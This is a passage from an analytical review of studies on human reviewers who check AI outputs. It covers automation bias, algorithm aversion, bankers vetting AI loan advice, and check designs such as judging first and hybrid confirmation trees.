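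The label's effect is small compared with the error teachers left in place under either label. The work came with a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could calculate the fair grade in a few seconds. Even so, the average teacher corrected at most about half of the error in the suggested grade. Some of the remaining error was probably deliberate. Teachers may not want to give a struggling pupil 2 out of 10, and several wrote that grades should take account of illness or family circumstances. But kindness can't explain why they left a good pupil's grade too low, or why they did so more often when the suggestion was attributed to an AI.

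Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is doubtful, since teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, and gave those ratings after grading the work. The effect was clear among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but not among the rest. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better reviewers.

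The kind of error that people let through may depend on the field. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. An organisation that tests its reviewers should therefore plant errors in both directions, because reviewers who catch most errors in one direction may miss many in the other.

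### Why people check a good tool less

A reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model of this problem, in which the reviewer can either accept the tool's advice without effort or work to find out the truth. She makes the effort only if an error is likely enough to justify it.

Suppose checking an output takes a reviewer effort equal to 15% of what a right decision is worth to her. If the tool is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, she checks everything and is always right. If the tool is right 90% of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she accepts everything and makes worse decisions with the better tool, getting 10% of them wrong.

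In the model, decisions are perfect when the tool is useless, because the reviewer always checks, and when it is flawless, because she never needs to. They are worse when the tool's quality is somewhere in between. Real reviewers can't always find the truth by trying harder, so a weak tool would not lead to perfect decisions in practice. A gatekeeper may also have less reason to make an effort than Dell'Acqua's reviewer, because the user bears most of the harm from an error.

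Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from an OECD dataset that included the applicants' maths test scores, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which.

Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. Recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

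Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get the best joint result from a weaker AI. But the better tool might do best with no reviewer at all, and a firm should check this before choosing a worse one to keep its reviewers attentive. The recruiters were making their own decisions about each applicant. A gatekeeper who only has to approve a finished answer can avoid effort even more easily.

### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

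People sometimes resist a tool when its output is wrong. The call workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some families' scores as if parts of their records were empty. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change the tool's recommendation.

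The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They needed approval if the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home as very high.

They could do this because they didn't depend on the score. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history with child welfare services and the courts. If the fault had turned part of that history into a zero, a worker could still find it in the records. She didn't have to suspect a fault. Someone who decides mainly from the call and the records will agree with right scores more often than with wrong ones, because her own view tends to be right.

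The participants in the heart-sound study also had their own evidence, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked. One difference is that the AI there answered exactly the question they had to answer, whereas the risk score was only one of several things call workers had to consider. The county didn't expect call workers to follow the score every time, and they had to form a view of the whole case whatever the score was. A gatekeeper who receives a finished draft is more like the heart-sound participants, because she can approve it without forming her own view.

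This evidence is valuable because it comes from real decisions, but the errors were not randomly assigned. Families with long records had more information to lose when a query returned a zero, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made workers more careful.

### Right outputs that reviewers hold back

Participants in the heart-sound study also rejected good advice. The AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, so accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81.5%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the right recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. Even if they always caught it, they were only about 4.9 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, below the ratio of 6 needed in the worked model for a tool of this quality.

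Alex Moehring, an economist who has studied fact-checkers and radiologists, describes a similar pattern in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, an interview with Krass (2025). The fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The main cause was that they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

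The radiologists underused the AI for a different reason. They judged the accuracy of their own readings well, probably because they had made so many, but they gave the AI too little weight. It outperformed about three quarters of them, yet their average accuracy didn't improve when they could see its assessments. Showing the fact-checkers how often they are wrong could reduce their mistakes, but it would do little for the radiologists, who need to learn how often the AI is right.

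*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the type of task helps predict which mistake people make. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle already know the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of how people will behave. The fact-checkers and radiologists don't fit this pattern, because they relied on the AI too little on tasks where the truth was knowable in principle.

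Reviewers may also reject an output because of how accepting it would look to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would rate them, and 30% would be invited back at double pay. The specialist saw how many of each freelancer's final answers were right and, for some freelancers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

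Workers whose use of the AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but were no more accurate on them and no better at choosing when to switch. For every 100 switches they gave up, they lost a net total of roughly 60 correct answers.

The workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same job with the same AI. They still held back from switching to the AI's answers, mainly because they feared seeming unsure of their own judgement. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference. The fear had some basis, since workers who later rated one another lowered their ratings slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

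A gatekeeper's approval rate is a similar trace. A supervisor who approves 99% of drafts may start to change some of them to show that she is needed if her manager can see that rate. Almog's workers made their own decisions and were trying to win a contract, so the size of the effect may be different for a salaried reviewer. The effect may be strongest among the best reviewers. In two online experiments, Erlei and Meub (2024) found that highly able experts were less likely than others to invest in an algorithmic aid when they had a reputation to build. Without that incentive, ability made no difference to whether they invested.

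Evidence from working gatekeepers is harder to interpret, because nobody knows for certain which outputs were right. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients and had to edit nearly all the drafts they did use. This doesn't necessarily contradict Biro's simulation, in which doctors left most of the errors in place, because a clinician can edit a draft without catching its errors. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a doctor could easily shorten one and leave a wrong fact in it.

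A clinician who ignores a good draft usually writes her own reply, so the false block takes some of her time but may not harm the patient.

Teaching assistants in a large economics course disagreed with their AI less often, accepting 88% of its judgements based on the marking criteria and correcting the other 12%. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) describes a trial with 354 students, in which an AI suggested feedback on essays and the assistants decided what to keep, edit or discard. Students who received this feedback improved their essays more than students who received feedback from humans alone.

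The university takes the corrections as a sign that human oversight matters, but these figures, like any approval rate, don't show who was right. A second group of markers who didn't know which judgements came from the AI could help settle that.

### When users do the filtering

Without a gatekeeper, users still filter the advice by choosing which parts to follow. Researchers rarely learn what would have happened if users had followed the rest. Investment is an exception, because researchers can use market prices to value a portfolio that nobody bought.

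Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026) studied customers of an AI-powered investment adviser in the United States, according to Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*. Between February and June 2024, customers had 3,141 conversations with the AI, received 4,535 recommended portfolios and invested in about 10% of them. The researchers compared the later performance of the portfolios customers chose with that of the portfolios they passed over.

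The portfolios customers chose had lower Sharpe ratios, which measure how much an investment earns above a safe return for each unit of risk. They were riskier but did not earn more. On average, customers would have done better by choosing at random from the AI's recommendations.

Customers seem to have responded to things that had little to do with quality. The odds that a customer would invest were 62% higher if the conversation ended while the market was open, 36% higher if she had mentioned a stock or fund by its symbol, and 43% higher if the AI's tone was positive rather than neutral. Financially sophisticated customers were no better at filtering the advice than the others. Tone could mislead professional reviewers too, since a language model can give a bad answer in a positive tone.

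Customers also made the advice worse before they filtered it. The last portfolio in a long conversation consistently did worse than the first, as customers steered the AI towards fewer stocks and recent winners. After two quarters, the Sharpe ratio was about 2% lower for each additional message a customer sent. Customers who send many messages may differ from those who send few, but this can't easily explain the decline within single conversations.

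Two quarters is a short time to judge an investment, and the customers were risking their own money, which should have made them careful. The study had no expert reviewers, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have done better. But the result does affect the comparison between a gatekeeper and direct access, because in the worked model users follow right and wrong advice equally often. If they follow wrong advice more often, direct access is less accurate than in the model, and even a mediocre gatekeeper may be an improvement.

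### When reviewers can tell right from wrong

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the human and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the human alone. When the AI was good, their participants did not meet the first standard, and when it was bad, they did not meet the second. The paper compares both failures with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The second standard is too demanding for many gatekeepers, because without them users would often rely on their own judgement, which is usually weaker than an expert's.

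Reviewers have the best chance of meeting either standard when they have information that the tool lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that such information improved radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions did not improve it on average (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). One reason is that the radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's as separate evidence, even though both came from the same X-ray.

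Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises her estimate to 50%. The AI also gives 50%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will go up to 90%. Moehring reports in Krass's interview that radiologists became so much less accurate when the AI was uncertain that they would have done better without it.

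A supervisor who checks a draft against the web pages the tool used runs the same risk. She can catch a draft that misquotes a page, but if the page is out of date, her agreement with the tool is little evidence that the draft is right. She would learn more by talking to the adviser about the client.

Reviewers need to learn when they were wrong, in addition to having the right information. The Greek teachers had the right answers in front of them and still left harsh grades too low. The recruiters with the weaker AI improved with practice, while the participants in the heart-sound study, who apparently never learned the right answers during the task, lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Most gatekeepers hear only about the bad answers they let through, which could make them too strict over time.

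A proper check also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. In a different study, the tools took about a minute to produce a first draft. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely on a tool too much. A clinic that counts only the minutes saved on drafting may therefore leave its staff too little time to check the notes.

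Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary of a commentary on medical AI, lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The call workers had limited authority, since they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval, but they still resisted wrong scores. The participants in the heart-sound study were free to reject any recommendation but often accepted them. Authority is necessary, but it seems to help little when reviewers don't know that anything is wrong.

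Skill at the underlying task doesn't reliably help reviewers. Experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI, but their habit of thinking for themselves hurt their performance when the AI was perfect. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, and more sophisticated investors were no better at choosing between portfolios. A gatekeeper needs to know where the particular tool tends to fail, which years of practice in medicine or finance don't teach. An organisation that picks its most senior people as reviewers should still test them on both correct and incorrect outputs from the tool they will be checking.

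## What a human check does to uptake

In some experiments on how a human check affects uptake, people can correct the advice they use. In others, someone else has vetted the advice before they see it. The second kind is closer to the situation of a gatekeeper's users, who have no say in the vetting. The first kind is a better guide to the gatekeeper herself, because she decides what happens to each output.

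### People who keep the last word

After describing algorithm aversion in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to reduce it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to forecast American high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of test takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as her region and favourite subject. They could make their own forecasts or use those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned them more money.

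In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
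| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and changing its forecasts by 2 percentiles could reduce that error by 2 at most. The people who came to accept the model therefore had little reason to expect better forecasts from it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result and hardly care how much.

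People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

Accuracy improved in the first two experiments because more people used the model, which forecast better than they did. People's changes to the model's forecasts didn't help. In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. People who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked made larger errors than people who had to accept them. People who could change each forecast by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the model.

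For the next ten forecasts, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited changes to the model's forecasts, 18.2 for those who used them unchanged, 20.3 for those who changed them freely and 24.5 for those who ignored them. Different kinds of people may have chosen each method, but the order fits the results of the first round.

### What their changes cost

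Sele and Chugunova used the same task and the same model in Zurich but removed the option of forecasting alone. Their 292 participants had to choose between the model and a person who had done the task online earlier. The researchers selected human forecasts that were within 2 percentiles of the model's. They told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

Each participant forecast the ranks of 20 students and chose a source before every block of five. For 108 participants, the source's forecast was final. The other 184 could change each forecast before submitting it. The researchers sometimes gave these participants the source they hadn't chosen, to test whether people are better at correcting a source they prefer, and found that they were not.

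| Measure | Delegated completely | Could change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the model | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of the submitted forecast | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |
| Confidence in the submitted forecast (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |

People who could intervene were more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but their forecasts were slightly worse. They changed 63% of the forecasts they received. They changed the model's forecasts as often as the other person's, though by a little less.

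Participants also adjusted the least accurate forecasts less, although a check matters most for these. They changed 60% of the forecasts in the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When they did change one of these forecasts, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human oversight can increase the use of an algorithm while making decisions less accurate, and that their participants failed as an emergency brake.

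That describes the experiment correctly, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The loss of accuracy was 0.6 percentiles, about 3% of the average error. The participants were 24 years old on average, were mostly students at a Swiss technical university, and were judging American teenagers. They got no feedback on their performance and saw only the profile that the model had already used.

People missed the errors largely because they had no information beyond the student's profile. The model's forecast is roughly what the profile suggests, so a large error usually means that the student did far better or far worse than anyone would expect from the profile. If the profile suggests a rank of 40 and the student's actual rank is 80, nothing in the profile shows that the forecast is wrong. Even an expert with the same profile would probably have missed most of these errors.

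Participants changed good and bad forecasts at different rates, with a gap of 4 percentage points. But everyone saw the same 20 students, and the large errors concern only about five of them, so some peculiarity of those five could explain the gap. One possibility is how high or low their forecasts were, since participants were less likely to change very high or very low forecasts. The researchers' statistics allow for differences between participants but not for the small number of students. The call workers in Allegheny County had much more information than the risk score, so they are a fairer test of which errors an informed person can catch.

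The experiment also could not show any benefit from higher uptake, because the person participants could choose instead of the model was just as accurate. The result might differ if the alternative were people's own forecasts. Suppose people who forecast alone are off by 24.5 percentiles, like those who ignored the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment. If 66% use a model that is off by 17.4 and the rest forecast alone, the average error is 19.8. If 73% use the model but their changes to its forecasts raise its error to 18.0, the average error is still about 19.8, because the extra uptake almost exactly offsets the loss of accuracy.

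If uptake rose from 32% to 76%, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, the average error would instead fall from 22.2 to 19.6. Letting people change a good tool's advice is therefore worthwhile if many would otherwise refuse to use the tool, but there is little to gain if most would use it anyway, as in Zurich.

These results suggest that a gatekeeper will accept a tool more readily if she can edit its output, and that her edits may do slight harm if she knows nothing the tool doesn't. The results don't show how her users will react.

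### Advice that a banker has vetted

The best evidence on users comes from one of Germany's largest savings banks. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with the bank in autumn 2021, when it was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Investors would earn interest if the borrower repaid and lose their money if the borrower defaulted. The researchers trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the borrower's income and the interest rate. It was right about 73% of the time on loans it had not been trained on.

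In the first stage, 27 bankers each judged ten loans on their own. They then saw the AI's risk rating for each loan and judged it again, with the final say on what to recommend. The researchers paid them for correct recommendations. The bankers took some notice of the AI. Before they saw its ratings, their recommendations matched its own about 59% of the time, and afterward they matched 70% of the time.

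On average, the bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and Yang and colleagues write that giving the banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the study had only 27 bankers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the result doesn't show that the quality was equal. At the lower end of that range, the bankers would be making a good deal of the advice worse. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, so there was no strong reason to expect them to improve on it.

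In the second stage, research assistants approached customers in two branches, and 130 gave usable answers. Each customer received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it or keep it. At least one in ten participants would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. Customers decided first without advice and then again after seeing a recommendation and a risk rating on a screen. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three sources of advice.

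| Source named to the customer | Where the advice came from | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI alone | 45 |
| A banker who worked with an AI and had the final say | The bankers' most common final judgement | 42 |
| A banker | The same judgement, with no mention of the AI | 43 |

The bankers' advice and the AI's advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. The bankers had corrected one of the AI's mistakes and changed one of its right recommendations to a wrong one.

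Customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone, with a margin of error of about 9 points. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* found a similar effect of 18.4 points when a clinician was involved, but its patients only said what they would choose, while the bank's customers stood to win or lose money.

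Both groups saw the same advice on four loans, which allows a simpler comparison. Customers with the AI's advice agreed with it 69% of the time before they saw it and 68% afterwards, so it had no overall effect on these loans. When a banker was involved, agreement rose from 66% to 79%.

Customers who saw the "banker" label, and so thought a banker had worked alone, followed the advice about as closely as those who thought a banker had worked with AI. The estimate was 5 points higher for the banker alone, which was not significant. If customers had valued the combination, they should have followed the banker-only advice less. With just over 40 customers in each group, a difference of 10 points in that direction remains possible, but there is no sign that customers wanted both.

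The effect was stronger for riskier loans. A banker's involvement raised agreement by 21.3 points on loans that the adviser rated more than moderately risky and by 9.4 points on safer loans, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The gap between the two figures is about as large as the margin of error on either one, so this pattern alone would be weak evidence that the effect depends on risk.

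The customers read a description of their adviser and then saw recommendations under a heading such as "Your savings bank advisor", but no banker spoke to them about the loans. A banker who explained her reasons in person might well have had a larger effect.

### What the customers gained

Yang and colleagues report that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. The figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of the payoff, so it does not mean that these customers ended up with 45% more money. On that scale, falling from €100 to nothing counts nearly seven times as much as doubling the €100. The result mainly reflects customers who avoided losing their stake.

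The advice looks worse when judged by average earnings. The table shows what a customer would have earned by always following each source, calculated from the loan terms and outcomes that Yang and colleagues list. The last two rows show the actual averages for customers in all three groups.

| Decisions | Average payoff per loan |
|---|---|
| Keep the €100 every time | €100.0 |
| Follow the AI every time | €107.5 |
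| Follow the bankers every time | €111.2 |
| Customers' own choices before advice | €115.2 |
| Customers' final choices after advice | €110.8 |

On average, customers earned slightly less after advice than before it. Both sources told them to decline a risky loan that would have more than doubled their money, and with only ten loans, one lucky borrower has a large effect on the average. Whether customers were better off depends on how much they minded losing their stake, since following the advice exactly meant losing it on only one loan in ten.

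A more serious limit on the welfare result is that the comparison between the groups rests, in effect, on only four of the ten loans, and the advice on all four was right. The researchers allowed for differences between the AI's advice and the bankers' by comparing customers who had seen the same advice on the same loan, but the two sources gave different ratings or recommendations on the other six loans. On the four that remained, both sources advised customers to invest in two loans that the borrowers repaid and to decline two on which the borrowers defaulted.

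Customers who followed this advice more closely were almost bound to gain. The log result for riskier loans corresponds to about 17 more customers in every 100 declining a loan that later defaulted. But the comparison includes no wrong advice, so it can't show whether customers would have taken a bad loan just as readily on a banker's advice. Yang and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on poor advice if a human endorses it.

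### Reassurance or information

A user might follow vetted advice more closely because she takes the check as evidence that the advice is right, or just because the check makes her feel safer. That feeling doesn't depend on how many errors the gatekeeper catches, so it could make her follow wrong advice more closely too.

People give more weight to advisers described as better, but they also give a good deal of weight to advisers they have reason to doubt. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from about 17,000 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one.

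The bank's customers had some reason to think that a banker would improve the advice. The researchers described her as able to combine her expertise with the AI's output to give a more accurate assessment, and said that her commission gave her no reason to mislead customers. Customers who received advice from the AI alone read that, in a test, it had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted. The field experiment can't separate the banker's effect from that of these descriptions.

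Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment online in 2024 with 100 German speakers, 87 of whom they included in the analysis. The participants saw the same ten loans. This time they all received identical advice, and the researchers told everyone it was right in about 70% of cases. Half believed the advice came from an AI, while the other half believed a banker had used an AI and made the final recommendation.

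Agreement was 7.1 points higher when a banker was involved. Both groups had the same advice with the same stated accuracy, so accuracy can't justify the difference. Participants also didn't seem to have a high opinion of bankers to begin with. Before learning who would advise them, they guessed on average that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and that a banker would be right significantly less often.

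The researchers' explanation is emotional trust, which they measured partly by asking how secure people felt about relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement made people who had been unsure of their first decisions feel more secure, and people who felt more secure followed the advice more closely. The researchers attribute about 4 points of extra agreement among the unsure to this increase in trust, and they found no such effect among people who had been confident. The field result for riskier loans fits this explanation, since customers presumably felt least sure about those loans.

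The evidence for emotional trust as the explanation is only suggestive. When the researchers took it into account, the effect of the banker fell only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of the effect remains unexplained. They also asked about trust after participants had made their final decisions, and people who have just followed an adviser may report feeling secure because they did so. To test the rival explanation, the researchers asked how competent the adviser seemed, but the answers to those questions were not very consistent with one another. They dropped one question as ambiguous, and such an unreliable scale could easily miss a real effect.

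Reassurance is still the better of the two explanations. It fits the online result, where people followed the banker although they had no reason to think her advice was more accurate. It also fits the forecasting experiments, where letting people move a forecast by 2 percentiles led another fifth of the participants to use the forecasts. In both cases, the human contribution raised uptake by far more than it could have improved the advice.

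If that is right, a gatekeeper who checks badly may raise uptake almost as much as one who checks well. In the worked model, extra uptake lowers accuracy when the approved outputs are worse than the users' own judgement. Reassurance is also strongest among people who are unsure, who are probably the least able to notice that an approved answer is wrong. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' sarcasm task, the human label raised uptake without any extra gain in accuracy, which is an early sign of the problem.

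A bank could test this directly by giving customers some recommendations it knows are wrong, with and without a banker's name on them, and correcting them before any transaction goes through. If customers followed the wrong recommendations more closely when they carried the banker's name, the label would be harmful. The bank could also tell some customers how often the banker catches the AI's mistakes. Customers who respond to information should give less weight to a banker with a poor record, while those who only want reassurance would hardly react.

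### Where people do not prefer the human

Several reviews have combined experiments that compare human and AI advice, and the average preference for humans is modest. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed responses from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen reaction to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to an AI roughly 56 times in 100. They also found that reactions varied with the field and with what the experimenters called the AI.

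People prefer AI in some cases, though the average doesn't show this. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need to be tailored to them as individuals. MIT Sloan gives the examples of predicting a product's sales and identifying the period of a painting. In such cases, people preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In all other cases, they preferred the human by about twice as much.

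Sele and Chugunova's participants fit this pattern, since forecasting a stranger's test score is a statistical task with no personal side. Sele and Chugunova also report that 88% of participants chose an algorithm over a person in one experiment in Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), where the algorithm was almost perfect. The human alternative matters too. In Zurich it was an anonymous online worker, and people might have felt differently about an experienced teacher.

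Preferences also depend on whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice rated human and AI advice about equally, while those who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little to do with them. In the summary's example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

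This distinction helps to explain the German results. Predicting loan defaults is the kind of statistical task for which people would be expected to prefer AI, and the online participants did expect an AI to be more accurate than a banker, but they followed the advice more closely when a banker had made the final decision. A person can think the machine is the better forecaster and still want a human involved before she commits her money. An organisation that surveys people about their trust in its AI may therefore underestimate how much a gatekeeper would change their behaviour.

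These reviews mostly compare a human with an AI, whereas a gatekeeper's users compare an AI with a human who uses one. The bank experiment suggests that the human's involvement matters most, since customers didn't mind that the banker had used an AI. That may not be true everywhere, as Yang and colleagues note that people tend to value creative work less when they learn that generative AI helped to make it. Logg and colleagues observe that companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as purely human, which suggests that some expect a similar reaction to advice. Later disclosure rules limit this practice.

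The size of the effect may also be changing. The Zurich experiment and the German field experiment both took place in autumn 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, when few people had taken advice from a chatbot. In the 2024 online version of the German experiment, the effect was about half as large. Growing comfort with AI could explain the drop, but so could the online version's different participants and more even-handed descriptions, and the difference between the two estimates is small enough to be chance.

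Customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, though, according to Miederer's *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026). *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) combined 327 studies and found that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance. A customer who has used a good tool for a year may need less reassurance than a first-time user. The experiments at the bank and in Zurich each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the effect of a human check wears off.

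For now, a gatekeeper seems most likely to raise uptake when a decision is personal and the user is unsure what to do, as with a diagnosis or a large investment. A gatekeeper will probably add little to the uptake of a sales forecast. Wrong advice also does the most damage in personal, uncertain decisions, so a poor check is riskiest for the organisations where human checks raise uptake most.

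## Ways to build a better check

Reviewers' mistakes depend partly on how they receive the AI's output. They usually see it for every case, before they have formed their own view, and sometimes with a precise score. Researchers have tried changing each of these features, but mostly with people making their own decisions rather than gatekeepers. An organisation should therefore test these designs on its own reviewers before adopting them.

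### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Reviewers who have already recorded a view should be harder to mislead.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared judging before and after seeing an AI's rating, in a study of 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others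 judged first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its mistake. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the mistake too. Their final rating was right in 43.2% of cases, against 34.2% for those who had seen the AI first, and that difference could be due to chance.

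Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, while 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the evidence and the AI's rating. A gatekeeper might similarly soften a wrong draft when she should withhold it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again made no significant difference to how well people handled the AI's mistakes once they had seen them.

Other evidence on answering first is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's first. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not help participants reject the faulty AI. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that answering first made no systematic difference to professional loan specialists either.

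All these participants were deciding for themselves, although choosing whether to confirm or change an AI's rating is similar to what a gatekeeper does. Judging first also takes time. A doctor who writes her own reply before reading the AI's draft saves no time by having the draft. She could note only the main point, such as whether the patient needs an appointment today, but these experiments didn't test that.

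### Keeping the two judgements apart

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first, an AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* examines a similar procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT). A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without the AI's influence. With this procedure, nobody has to find the flaw in a persuasive draft or admit to changing their mind.

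Suppose that both people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| First person and AI | Share of cases | Cases that end with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% | 68% |
| Both wrong | 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% | 0% |
| They disagree | 29% | 0.29 × 0.80 = 23.2% |
| All cases | 100% | 91.2% |

The procedure is right 91.2% of the time, more often than the AI or either person alone, and needs the second person in only 29% of cases. Those disputed cases contain about two thirds of the remaining errors, so the organisation knows where to look for most of them.

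The gain depends heavily on people's errors being independent of the AI's. If people are still right 80% of the time overall but only half the time on questions that the AI gets wrong, accuracy falls to 86.9%, less than 2 percentage points above the AI alone.

The researchers applied the HCT to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided. In all ten datasets, the HCT was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

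The HCT was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if the AI was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong.

The HCT came out ahead because the AI was right 77% of the time. At those rates, the HCT's advantage would disappear if following wrong advice did about three times as much harm as missing right advice. It is therefore a poor choice for a gatekeeper whose main job is to stop rare but dangerous answers.

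How well the HCT works depends heavily on who the second person is. When the first person was in the least accurate third, the HCT beat ordinary advice by 17 points if the second person was in the most accurate third, but did about 1 point worse than ordinary advice if the second person was also in the least accurate third. An organisation should therefore save its most accurate reviewers for disputed cases.

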